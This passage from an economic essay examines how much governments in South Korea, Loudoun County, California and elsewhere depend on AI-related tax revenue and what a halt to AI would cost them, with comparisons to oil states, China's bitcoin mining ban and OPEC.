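Governments can also collect AI income by owning part of the companies. Faivre and Cen describe a bill introduced by US Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public investment fund. They also cite a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a fund that would share the gains from owning AI capital. OpenAI has since revived the idea in a policy paper.

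OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited by the commentator thomaster in *The State–AI Merger*. A public fund might hold the shares, like the one in which Alaska saves part of its oil income. The discussions had not produced an agreement when thomaster wrote.

A 5% stake in an AI company would bring the government's share of profit only slightly closer to Norway's share from oil. On $100 of profit, the government would receive $21 in tax and be entitled to 5% of the remaining $79, or about $25 in total. To lose $78 from a halt, it would have to own 72% of the company.

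A government's stake in an AI developer would matter more while the developer was losing money. The government would have no corporate tax revenue from the developer to lose in that period, but its shares could still fall in value. If the developer were worth $1 trillion and a halt cut its value by half, a 5% stake would lose $25 billion. That would not leave a gap in the year's budget unless the government had planned to sell shares or spend dividends, but it would still be a visible loss of public money caused by ministers.

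A share of the revenue from chip sales would work more like an oil royalty. Suppose a government took 10% of the price of every chip a company exported, and the company made $40 of profit on each $100 of sales before paying the government. The government would collect $10 from the revenue share and $6.30 in tax at 21% on the remaining $30. If sales stopped, it would lose about $41 for every $100 of that profit, nearly twice as much as from corporate tax alone. The payments would also end as soon as deliveries did, whereas a shareholder might wait years for a dividend.

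Ownership can create a conflict of interest even when the sums are small. thomaster asks what a regulator would do if delaying a new model reduced the value of the government's own shares. The Dutch government faced a similar conflict over the Groningen gas field, where its financial interest was far larger. An independent fund that ministers couldn't use for ordinary spending might reduce this conflict.

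Some governments are investing on a smaller scale. Britain has set up a fund of up to £500 million to buy shares in domestic AI companies and give them access to public computing. Losing the whole fund would cost the government much less than losing the tax paid by firms that use AI.

The Gulf states are going furthest towards owning AI as they own oil. According to thomaster, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company chaired by the crown prince that builds data centres and develops Arabic models. Humain has sought finance for about two gigawatts of computing capacity. In Abu Dhabi, the AI company G42 is working with OpenAI and other American companies on a one-gigawatt site, with a first phase of 200 megawatts planned for 2026. Qatar has created a company called Qai and agreed a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the investment firm Brookfield.

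If these companies become profitable, their governments will receive much more of each $100 than the United States does from a private developer. A fully state-owned company passes all of its profit to the government as tax or dividends. If a minister ordered it to stop, lenders and foreign partners might still have claims. The government would also have less control than it has over an oil field, because the data centres need imported chips and some depend on American partners.

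State ownership would make AI more like oil in who receives the profit. But if Saudi Arabia shut Humain's data centres for a year, it could not sell the unused computing time later, as it could with oil left in the ground.

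## How far South Korea, Loudoun County and California depend on AI revenue

Few governments own AI companies the way Saudi Arabia owns Humain. Most of the revenue governments received from AI in 2026 came through ordinary taxes, and in three places the sums were already large. South Korea taxes the profits of chip makers, Loudoun County in Virginia taxes the equipment inside data centres, and California taxes gains on shares and the pay of technology workers. None of the three budgets lists AI revenue separately, so any estimate has to start from broader totals for chips, data centres or shares.

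### South Korea: chip makers' profits

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make much of the world's computer memory, which AI data centres need in large quantities. In September 2026, South Korea's finance ministry expected the two companies to earn a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won for the year, seven times their 2025 profit. The ministry forecast record tax revenue of 478.6 trillion won, or about $353 billion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026).

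| Tax | 2026 forecast, trillion won | Increase on 2025, trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 136.4 | 52 |
| Individual income tax | 152.4 | 22 |
| Value-added tax | 89.0 | 10 |
| All other taxes | 100.8 | 21 |
| Total | 478.6 | 105 |

Corporate tax, up 61.2%, accounts for half of the increase. The boom has also raised revenue from other taxes, because chip makers and financial companies are paying large bonuses and people are trading more shares. The government has already collected most of the money. Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026) reports that it had collected 385.0 trillion won by the end of September. Two taxes that rise with share trading had brought in 17.8 trillion won more than a year earlier, nearly a fifth of the total increase. South Korea therefore depends on heavy share trading as well as on chip sales.

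The ministry expects corporate tax to raise 216.7 trillion won in 2027, against 180 trillion from income tax (Park 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Corporate tax last raised more than income tax in 2012. Drago and Laine predict such a shift from taxing people to taxing AI profits, but they expect shrinking wages to cause it. In South Korea, income tax revenue is growing too, so tax revenue from the chip boom has so far supplemented taxes on people's work rather than replacing them.

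#### How much of it comes from AI

The ministry's forecasts don't separate memory for AI from memory for phones and laptops. Even a split by product would miss part of AI's effect, because manufacturers can move factory capacity from ordinary memory to AI memory, which makes ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive.

Two calculations give a rough range for AI's share of tax revenue. Corporate tax reached its previous peak, 103.6 trillion won, in 2022, before the AI boom. If an ordinary good year for chips would have brought in the same amount in 2026, AI accounts for the other 33 trillion won of corporate tax, or 7% of all tax revenue. If total revenue would otherwise have stayed at its 2025 level, AI accounts for the whole increase of 105 trillion won, or 22%. The first calculation leaves out the bonuses and the share trading. The second counts ordinary growth and inflation as AI revenue,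 but omits any AI revenue the government was already collecting in 2025.

AI's contribution to South Korea's tax revenue looks likely to grow. Corporate tax revenue would exceed its 2022 peak by 33 trillion won in 2026 and by 113 trillion won in 2027.

#### A halt ordered somewhere else

South Korea's corporate tax revenue fell by 40% between 2022 and 2024, to 62.5 trillion won, after the chip market slumped. The slump came from lower demand rather than an order to buy fewer chips. According to Park, the government had to revise its revenue projections in 2023 and 2024.

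A halt in the United States could have the same effect. If the American government paused the training of new models or limited new data centres, American companies would order less memory. The price of memory would also fall, because chipmakers that had expanded for the boom would compete for fewer orders. A lower price reduces profits by a larger percentage than sales, since the costs of running a chip factory hardly change. A company that sells memory for 100 trillion won at a cost of 40 trillion makes a profit of 60 trillion. If the price drops by 30% and the company sells just as many chips, its profit falls by half, to 30 trillion.

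If an American halt returned the two chip makers' yearly profit to its 2025 level of 91 trillion won, South Korea would lose about 109 trillion won a year in tax revenue, assuming the companies pay 20% of their profit in tax. That loss equals 23% of the country's 2026 tax revenue. The South Korean government would have had no say in the halt and could not restore the revenue by restarting anything at home. It would have some warning, because Korean companies pay part of the tax on each year's profit the following spring.

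American officials weighing a halt to AI would consider the loss to their own treasury and perhaps to American shareholders, but they would have less reason to consider South Korea's loss. An oil state that closes its own fields can't pass the loss on to another government in this way.

#### Saving the windfall

South Korea has used much of the windfall to borrow less. In the first nine months of 2026, its deficit outside the social security funds narrowed by 70.5 trillion won, about three-quarters of the extra tax. Even in the treasury's best year ever, that deficit was still 32.0 trillion won.

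The government also plans a Future Fund, which would take in revenue above expectations in strong years and pay it out in weak ones. How much it saves will depend on what the government expects. The supplementary budget for 2026 forecast 101.3 trillion won in corporate tax, and in September the ministry raised the forecast to 136.4 trillion. With the supplementary budget as the baseline, such a fund could have taken in the 35 trillion difference, a little less than the fall in corporate tax between 2022 and 2024. But the 2027 budget already counts on 216.7 trillion. If "expectations" means the budget forecast, the fund would receive money from the boom only if chip makers did even better than forecast, and revenue up to the forecast would pay for ordinary spending.

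Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute, a government-funded research body, sees other drawbacks. Lee told a forum in September that the fund could protect long-term investments from sudden cuts, but that it could also split public money among separate funds and give politicians too much freedom over how to spend it.

### Loudoun County: taxes on machines

Loudoun County, on the outskirts of Washington, has more than 250 data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*). They provide almost 40% of its tax revenue (Marketplace, *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?*, 2026). They are expected to bring in $1.3 billion in tax for the year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026), or about $3,000 for each of the county's roughly 440,000 residents.

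Almost 40% is an upper limit for AI's share of the tax. Companies built the county's first data centre nearly 30 years ago, and internet firms such as America Online settled there long before AI chatbots were in use. Many of the buildings still host websites, files and ordinary business software, which would keep running if governments halted AI. AI's share of the tax is probably higher than its share of the buildings, because owners pay the most tax on the newest machines.

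#### Why steady revenue needs new approvals

Loudoun taxes computer equipment on its value, which falls as the equipment ages. Suppose companies buy $1 billion of equipment every year, the county taxes it at 4% of its value, and the value drops each year by a fifth of the purchase price. A year's purchases bring in $40 million in their first year, followed by $32 million, $24 million, $16 million and $8 million. Once the county has equipment of all five ages, it collects $120 million a year.

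If companies stop buying machines, revenue falls to $80 million the next year and $48 million the year after, a 60% loss in two years, although most of the machines are still running. In practice, operators replace some old machines in their existing buildings, which slows the decline. According to Marketplace, the county has still had to keep approving new data centres to maintain its revenue.

Loudoun could therefore lose more revenue in the first year from a limit on AI growth than from a shutdown. If the government switched off AI services but companies left their servers in place, the county could keep taxing the servers until assessors lowered their value. If the government let companies keep running their existing servers but stopped them from buying new ones, revenue would start to shrink at the next assessment.

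#### Lower taxes and unhappy neighbours

Loudoun has spent its data centre money on schools and roads, among other things, and has cut property taxes by about 30% over the past decade. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, believes its rate is the lowest in the Washington area. The cuts make the revenue harder to give up. If the data centres paid nothing, other taxpayers would have to pay two-thirds more to fill the gap. Returning to the tax rates of ten years ago would not be enough, because it would raise only about 43% more from the same property.

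Residents complain that data centres use too much power and water, and many dislike living next to them. *Taxing the data centers* (Sowers, 2026) describes how industry supporters have answered the backlash by pointing to the tax revenue. But Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher on a fixed income, told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 a year more in property tax to stop the data centres. That might be enough to make up for refusing new ones for a while, but it would cover only a fraction of the extra tax a household would owe if the existing ones closed.

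By August 2026 Loudoun County had begun to limit data centre construction. This counts somewhat against the claim that governments protect whatever funds them, since few governments rely on data centres as much as Loudoun does. But the existing data centres will stay in service, so the county will lose revenue gradually as their equipment ages. Voters who would accept that might object to losing 40% of the county's revenue at once.

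Loudoun set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund a few years ago, and most of its money will come from data centre taxes. Wertz says the fund is meant to cover gaps when an estimate is wrong. It would help in a short halt. After a lasting one, the county would have to raise revenue or cut spending, the two options its budget director, Megan Bourke, gave Marketplace.

#### Virginia's tax on electricity

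Virginia's interests differ from Loudoun County's. The state long ago exempted data centre equipment from sales tax, and opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. Even if they are right, the county can still gain, because it collects the property tax while the state gives up most of the sales tax.

In 2026 Virginia added its electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour but kept the exemption. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls it the first statewide tax in the US on data centres' electricity use. The tax applies to every kind of data centre, so it doesn't measure AI revenue either.

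Unlike Loudoun's tax on equipment, the electricity tax depends on whether the machines run. Revenue would stop immediately if the machines were switched off, but would not change if operators only stopped buying new ones. The general budget receives at most $600 million from the tax, which could soften the effect of a halt. If data centres drew an average of 8 gigawatts, the tax would raise about $771 million, of which $171 million would go towards operators' refunds. If a halt cut consumption by a fifth, operators would lose most of their refunds, but the general budget would still receive its full $600 million. If consumption fell by half, the general budget would lose about $215 million.

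### California: share gains and technology pay

California collects much more tax from people who own shares in AI companies than from the companies' buildings or electricity. The richest 1% of Californians pay nearly half of the state's income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). Their taxable income rises when share prices rise.

In September 2026, a fiscal office for Republicans in the California Senate calculated that projected tax revenue had risen by $53 billion since the 2025 budget, Marsden reports. The increase is in the General Fund, the state's main account, and covers the three financial years from July 2024 to June 2027, averaging about $18 billion a year. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, listed General Fund revenue of about $695 billion for the same three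 years, so the increase equals 7 to 8% of revenue.

The office attributed the revision to gains on AI-related shares. The $53 billion is only a rough measure of AI revenue, because it can include gains on shares that rose for other reasons and leaves out the AI gains that the 2025 budget had already assumed.

Like California, New York has this kind of income. In October it raised its tax projection for the current year by $8.1 billion, after Wall Street's profits rose by half in the first half of 2026. The state comptroller named AI spending, company mergers and busy trading among the causes.

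#### How share prices reach the budget

Technology companies pay their employees partly in shares. California taxes the shares as ordinary pay, based on their value the day the employee receives them, and the employer usually sells some to cover the tax. If an engineer is due 1,000 shares and they arrive when the price is $200, they count as $200,000 of pay, and at a 10% state tax rate the engineer owes $20,000. If the price drops to $150 before they arrive, the tax falls to $15,000, even though the engineer still has the same job.

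In December 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that stock pay at Californian technology companies brings the state roughly $10 billion a year. That is about 10% of the income tax that employers deduct from pay, and about 4% of General Fund revenue. The companies include Nvidia and Google, whose shares have risen with AI, but also Apple, which would still sell phones during a halt.

Share prices affect other pay as well. At the end of 2022, after the stock market fell sharply, employers withheld nearly $3 billion less in income tax than a year earlier. Stock pay at the large technology companies explained only a small part of the drop, and employment and wages were mostly flat. The analysts suspect that the market affects pay in ways their data don't capture.

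Capital gains tax arrives more slowly because investors owe it only after selling, and many pay months later. The Pacific Research Institute's *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California’s Upcoming Budget* finds that, since 2020, growth in California's income tax revenue has followed the Nasdaq share index with a delay of about ten months. The institute is a think tank that has criticised the state's reliance on the stock market.

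After share prices fall, an investor who bought at $20 and sells at $150 instead of $200 still has a large profit to tax. If fear of a halt made investors rush to sell, the state might collect more capital gains tax for a few months, much as oil owners who expect a ban may sell their stored oil early. But investors can sell the same shares only once, and those who bought near the peak would have losses to deduct.

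#### What the state has done with the money

California has used much of its AI windfall to maintain existing services. Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that the budget signed in June relied on AI revenue to delay large cuts to healthcare, especially for undocumented immigrants. The state has also been spending its savings, and even during a boom, the governor's January plan would have reduced reserves from $46.4 billion to $18.9 billion over two years.

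California's Legislative Analyst's Office said in May that each additional dollar of revenue requires about 50 cents of new spending, mostly on schools and community colleges. When it raised its revenue forecast by $25 billion, it therefore expected the budget to improve by only about $12 billion. It also warned the state to prepare for revenue to be tens of billions of dollars lower within one or two years.

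In November, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, said the share boom appeared to be a speculative bubble. Since late 2022, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies including many technology firms, had risen by more than 150%, and income tax revenue had grown at twice its usual rate. The office's main forecast assumed weaker revenue than recent collections suggest. It showed a $2 billion deficit at the end of the 2027–28 financial year and deficits of about $15 billion a year after that. Gabe Petek, who heads the office, told reporters that closing a gap that size would mean cancelling essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or introducing a tax bigger than the state's existing extra tax on its highest earners.

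The analysts also estimated the effects of a crash in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and fall throughout 2027. The deficit would then reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29, and the state's reserves and borrowing capacity would not cover it.

Jason Sisney, who writes a newsletter on the state budget, is more optimistic. He calculated that if taxes kept beating the June forecast as they had since April, revenue would end up about $30 billion above it by mid-2028. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected only about $11 billion. The $19 billion gap between these two reasonable projections is larger than the deficit that Petek thinks would be so hard to close. Sisney cautions that both projections may prove wrong (*Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*, 2026).

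California has taken steps to save more and rely less on revenue from shares. *California will tax downloaded software for the first time* (Stan, 2026) describes a ballot measure to save windfalls from AI companies' first public share sales, and a new sales tax on downloaded software that should raise $900 million. Revenue from the software tax doesn't depend directly on share prices, but it is small next to the $10 billion from stock pay.

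### Losing revenue before any machine stops

Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make, so its shares can fall as soon as a government seems likely to restrict it. On November 5, 2026, two days after the American midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell by 5.5%, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

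Shares remained unsteady for the next month, while AI companies' machines kept running. The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, lost 8.6% in the week to November 20 and had regained about half of that by November 24. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq Composite was slightly below its November 5 close, according to Xinhua. It was about 12% below its October record.

Doubts about profits explain at least part of these falls, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from fear of regulation. The falls had not yet reduced California's revenue in the published accounts, which ran only to October and showed taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April. If technology shares stayed 12% lower for a year, revenue from the tax on stock pay would fall by about $1.2 billion. Most of the effect on capital gains tax would come later, around the autumn of 2027 if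 the ten-month delay holds.

A government that seriously considered halting AI could cause a much larger fall. The Legislative Analyst's Office's crash scenario, which gives some idea of the cost, adds about $20 billion a year to California's deficit by 2028–29. If required school spending fell by 50 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, that would imply a revenue loss of about $40 billion, around a sixth of the General Fund.

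A halt might do less damage than a general crash, since investors could move their money from AI companies to others. It might do more damage if people expected it to last, because AI shares might then never recover. In either case the loss would start when investors came to expect a halt, so California could lose some revenue even if legislators proposed one and then dropped it.

The decision could also come from outside the state. *California tax collections remain strong* (Sisney, 2026), written the day after the elections, warns that collections would suffer if public policy turned against the industry in California or elsewhere. If the decision came from elsewhere, California would be in much the same position as South Korea, except that its revenue would fall at the prospect of a halt, while South Korea's corporate tax revenue would fall only once chip makers earned less.

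The cost of a halt depends on its timing. If the boom is a bubble, as California's analysts suspect, much of this revenue will disappear even without a halt. A halt in 2026 would then bring that loss forward, and a halt after the crash would cost California far less than an estimate based on today's revenue. A finance minister who assumed the boom would otherwise last forever would overestimate the cost of a halt.

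### Beside Kuwait

Kuwait's government depends on oil far more than any of these three depends on AI.

| Government | Source of the money | Share of revenue | Savings against a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Oil | Over 90% of government revenue | Worth over 600% of GDP |
| Loudoun County | Data centres of all kinds | Almost 40% of tax revenue | A stabilization fund, for errors in estimates |
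| South Korea | Corporate tax from all industries | 29% of national tax revenue in 2026; AI's part of all tax revenue perhaps 7 to 22% | A Future Fund, still planned |
| California | Upward revisions since the 2025 budget, mainly from AI-related shares | 7 to 8% of General Fund revenue over three years | $18.9 billion in the January 2026 plan |

The percentages don't measure quite the same thing. South Korea also receives social security contributions and other income, and taxes made up only 64% of its government's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026. California's figure covers only the recent increase, and a crash could take away about twice as much. Even so, none of the three comes near 90%. If AI revenue disappeared, Loudoun would keep at least three-fifths of its taxes, and South Korea and California would keep most of theirs, whereas Kuwait would have hardly any taxes to rely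 on without oil.

Yet Kuwait may be better able to survive a halt than California, even though Kuwait gets nine-tenths of its revenue from oil and California gets a tenth from AI. Kuwait has saved for decades, and its savings could cover even its wartime deficit for more than 20 years. California has already committed its AI revenue to healthcare, and its planned reserves would cover a $35 billion deficit for about six months. Its constitution requires a balanced budget, so it can't borrow through a long slump as South Korea could, and it may face painful cuts sooner than Kuwait.

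Kuwait's ministers also control the country's oil, except when war closes the Strait of Hormuz. None of the three AI-dependent governments has that much control over its AI revenue. Loudoun can refuse a new data center, but it can't decide whether companies buy new chips. South Korea can't make American companies order memory, and California can't stop Congress from alarming investors. The US federal government could order a halt that affected all three budgets. It gets only 7% of its own revenue from corporate tax, though it also taxes share gains and high pay. The governments with the most to lose relative to their budgets can't prevent a halt themselves, so they may have to lobby against one.

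## Halting alone and halting together with other countries

The US government could order a halt that cut revenue in California, Virginia and South Korea, but it couldn't stop developers in other countries from continuing. If AI work then moved abroad, the United States would lose tax revenue and the work would go on. An oil state's reserves can't move abroad, although other producers can sell more of their own oil. Governments that act together lose less to countries that don't join, and if they limit AI without stopping it, they might collect more revenue.

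### What owners gain from being able to leave

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, asked why governments let some taxpayers influence policy. In their model, which draws on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe, a ruler who needs money can get asset owners to pay tax more willingly by offering them policies they like. Bates and Lien concluded that owners get a better bargain the more easily they can move their assets.

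Suppose an AI company makes $100 of profit and could keep $75 of it in another country. It will stay as long as tax and regulation together cost it no more than $25. If a safety rule costs the company $15, the government can collect at most $10 in tax, and each additional dollar of regulatory cost lowers that limit by a dollar. An oil company can't move its field. If it also makes $100, the government can collect $60, impose the same $15 rule, and still leave the company $25 for continuing to produce.

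AI companies should therefore win more concessions than oil companies, which supports the view that AI is harder to halt. But a government makes these concessions to protect its revenue, so a company that already books its profit abroad has less to bargain with, unless the government also values its jobs or services.

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to question the claim that every government in a capitalist economy has to protect the people who own its productive wealth. They found that, with the right taxes and transfers, virtually any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

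A tax that lets companies deduct new investment immediately can leave their rate of return unchanged. Suppose the rate is 40% and a company buys a chip for $100. The deduction saves it $40 in tax on its other profits, so the chip costs it $60. A year later the chip has earned $110 and is worthless. The company keeps $66 after tax, a 10% return on its $60. Without the tax, it would have paid $100 and received $110, also a 10% return.

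The result changes if the company expects the tax rate to rise. If the rate rises to 60% before the chip earns anything, the company has still paid $60 but keeps only $44, a loss of 27%. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that policies which don't reduce investment once in force do reduce it while investors are waiting for them.

Wallerstein and Przeworski's *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995) later applied the argument to capital that can cross borders. In their analysis, mobility makes capital income harder to tax only when investors expect taxes to rise. A government with stable taxes can collect a lot from profits that companies don't reinvest, even if they are free to leave.

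Investors worry more about a possible halt than about a stable tax, because a halt could stop the income itself. If they see a one-in-five chance that the $100 chip will earn nothing, its expected income falls from $110 to $88, and few companies would buy it. Investment could fall long before the halt and stay low afterwards if investors feared another one. A government could limit this damage by deciding quickly and announcing what would end the halt.

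### What can leave and what has to stay

Some parts of an AI business can leave a country within hours, while others can't leave at all.

| Part of the business | How it could leave | What might slow it down | Revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer copies a file | Export rules and security checks | Tax on AI services, if foreign data centres supply them instead |
| Booked profit | The company transfers software rights to a foreign affiliate | Tax authorities, who may challenge the price | Corporate tax |
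| Staff | People move, or the company hires abroad | Visas, families, the pull of other local employers | Income tax and payroll tax, including tax on stock pay |
| Chips | The owner ships them | Export licences, and a shortage of powered buildings elsewhere | Tax on equipment and electricity |
| Buildings and grid connections | They stay | | Property tax, which falls as the site loses value |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under 15 minutes. Chips take longer to move but are still easy to transport. A machine with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so those in a site with 100,000 chips weigh around 1,600 tonnes, or about 16 loads for a large cargo plane.

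Finding somewhere abroad to run the chips is harder, because a new site needs a building, cooling and a grid connection, which can take years. An owner without a site ready might prefer to wait out a short halt, even though the chips would lose value. A cloud company with spare capacity in another country would only have to move the model weights. A two-month halt would therefore shift some AI services abroad but probably little hardware. If a halt looked permanent, owners would have reason to move any chips still worth the cost of shipping.

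### The obsolescing bargain

In the obsolescing bargain, foreign oil companies lost power to host governments once the companies had built their wells. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) traces this idea to Raymond Vernon's book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In the original model, a finished investment gives the host government leverage over the company that made it.

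The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies the idea to AI in its sixth chapter, *AI's Political Impact*. Data centres and chip factories require large investments in particular places, so the host government gains bargaining power once they are built. It can then withdraw a promised low tax rate or renegotiate access to land and electricity. Investors who expect this may make shorter commitments or ask for higher returns.

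Governments are still offering generous terms to attract data centres. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators, according to the World Bank. If India keeps that promise, a halt before 2047 would cost it no tax on the exempt profits. A later government could break the promise, but companies would then have reason to doubt its future promises.

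The evidence for obsolescing bargains comes mainly from oil and mining. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no similar built-in shift of power to the host country. Where technology kept changing and production was integrated across countries, the bargain obsolesced very slowly, and companies could even gain power over time. AI fits both conditions, so the World Bank's argument applies better to the buildings than to the chips and models inside them, which the host can't replace without a supplier's help.

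Even oil companies can move some of their assets abroad. Eden and colleagues recount how foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling new investments and enlisting the American government. In Mexico's car industry, by contrast, the government was strongest before the foreign companies had built anything, because the companies wanted access to Mexican customers. They gained power later, as they built ties with local suppliers.

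### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, a large computing industry that other countries still allowed. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's public record, and the winners receive new bitcoins. China had more mining than any other country, but *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that its share was already falling sharply before the ban.

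Researchers at Cambridge estimated how much of the world's mining took place in China.

| Period | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| June 2021, just before the ban | About 38% |
| July and August 2021 | Close to zero |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The June figure is indirect. Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that the world's mining power fell by 38% that month, roughly equal to China's earlier share. The United States gained most from the ban. Its share rose from 16.8% at the end of April to 35.4% at the end of August, while Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%.

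By late December, worldwide mining power had almost returned to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it reached a new record, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Kazakhstan lost some of the share it had gained, falling to 13.2% by January 2022. Power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted mining there, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

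Mining in China had apparently not stopped either. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have rebuilt more than a fifth of the world's capacity within a month. They thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. Small, scattered sites powered from outside the public grid also helped miners avoid the authorities. Between September and January, China's estimated mining power grew by about 30%, but its share of the world total fell slightly because mining grew faster elsewhere.

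These estimates are rough because they rest on data from a few mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, which covered between 32% and 38% of the world's mining power. But other data support the general picture. In October 2025, four years after the ban, China was the third-largest mining country with about 14% of the total, according to Hashrate Index figures in GMT Eight's *China Quietly Reclaims Its Place in Global Bitcoin Mining* (2025).

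Under a ban like this, the government loses tax revenue and fails to stop the activity. Miners who leave pay their taxes elsewhere, and those who hide are unlikely to declare their income.

AI computing would probably move abroad more slowly than Bitcoin mining did in 2021. Bitcoin's rules then fixed the reward at 6.25 bitcoins about every ten minutes, however many machines were competing for it. When 38% of the machines stopped, each remaining machine could expect about 61% more bitcoins once the network had adjusted, which gave miners abroad an immediate reason to expand. An AI company in another country would gain only if it could win the halted company's customers, and a government can forbid those customers to buy from it.

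AI training is also harder to hide than mining. Mining machines work almost independently, so a miner can spread them over many small buildings. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and a site like that can use as much electricity as a city. Running an existing model takes far less equipment, so a government that banned the use of models whose weights anyone can download might well end up with an untaxed underground industry like China's.

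### Moratoria and withdrawn tax breaks

Some governments have already given up AI revenue on a small scale by turning data centres away. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects in the United States, worth more than $156 billion, according to Data Center Watch research cited by the World Bank. Some counties and states suspended new data centre construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* describes such moratoria as giving local governments time to write rules and talk to residents.

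Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the bank Morgan Stanley treated community resistance as a material risk to new projects and advised investors to assess it as they would land, power or labour.

Most of what a county gives up is tax revenue. Data centres employ few permanent staff for their size, so the public case for them usually rests on the tax base and construction, according to *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers* in Issues in Science and Technology. The 48 projects averaged $3.25 billion each. If half of that was equipment and a county taxed equipment at 4% of its value, an average project would bring in $65 million in its first full year.

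It is unclear how many of these projects moved elsewhere, because the World Bank gives no count of them and the total combines projects that opponents stopped with those they only delayed. In Europe, opposition halted a planned Meta data centre in the Netherlands and a planned $1.1 billion Google data centre in Luxembourg in 2022. Google's project was moving forward again in Luxembourg by 2026, so the country may have postponed the revenue from it by several years without losing the data centre.

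Moving a project should be easier within the United States, because the developer can choose another county without leaving its market. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes how secretive site selection sets states and localities against each other and weakens their bargaining position. If every rejected project went to a neighbouring county, the county that refused would bear nearly all of the tax loss, and the country as a whole would lose little.

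Withdrawing a tax break is a different gamble, because it brings in money if data centres stay and loses money only if they leave or never come. Marsden reports that Maine and Nebraska have repealed their incentives, and that New Jersey has halved a planned $500 million programme of tax credits for AI and data centres. Arizona, Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have moved to pause or restrict new tax breaks. North Carolina began taxing data centres' electricity in 2026 and expects about $21.4 million from the change in the 2027 financial year, so its forecasters evidently think most data centres will stay.

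Minnesota ended a similar exemption in July 2025, and in November 2026 its officials still credited AI investment for much of the state's better economic outlook. This gives no sign that the tax drove the industry's benefits away. It doesn't rule out that some projects left, since the extra revenue came largely from corporate profits and capital gains, which depend on the national boom.

As more states withdraw their tax breaks, each risks less by doing so. In the earlier example, the AI company could demand low taxes because it could keep $75 of its profit elsewhere. If other governments' taxes reduced that to $65, the company would accept up to $35 of tax and regulation at home. The states get some of the benefit of coordinating even though they made their decisions separately.

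### When governments limit output together

Joint action can also raise the price of whatever governments restrict. How much it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers change their purchases when the price goes up by 1%. At an elasticity of −0.2, they buy 0.2% less. For a cut in output:

price rise ≈ cut in output ÷ size of the elasticity

revenue afterwards = revenue before × (1 − cut) × (1 + price rise)

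If suppliers cut output by 10% and the price elasticity of demand is −0.2, the price rises by about 50%. They sell 90% as much at 150% of the old price, so their revenue rises by 35%. At an elasticity of −1.5, the price rises by only about 7% and revenue falls by 4%.

| Cut in output | Change in revenue at an elasticity of −0.2 | Change in revenue at an elasticity of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +35% | −4% |
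| 40% | +80% | −24% |
| 80% | 0% | −69% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% |

The larger cuts are only illustrations, because they assume that customers respond the same way at prices far above today's. Governments might profit from limiting AI, but they couldn't profit from a full halt, because there would be nothing to sell. That result, shown in the last row, doesn't depend on how customers respond to higher prices.

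#### OPEC's mixed record

OPEC has sometimes raised its members' income by producing less. At the end of 2016 it agreed to cut output by about 4%, and Russia and several other producers joined in. Brent crude averaged $54 a barrel in 2017, up from $44 the year before. A member that made the full cut and sold at those prices would have earned about 18% more, though growing demand also helped raise prices.

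Saudi Arabia fared much worse in the 1980s. It cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3.5 million in 1985 to support the price, which still fell from about $37 to $28 a barrel. Customers had learned to use less oil, and producers outside OPEC, such as those in the North Sea, were pumping more. The value of Saudi output fell by about three-quarters. Saudi Arabia then gave up and raised production, and in 1986 the price roughly halved.

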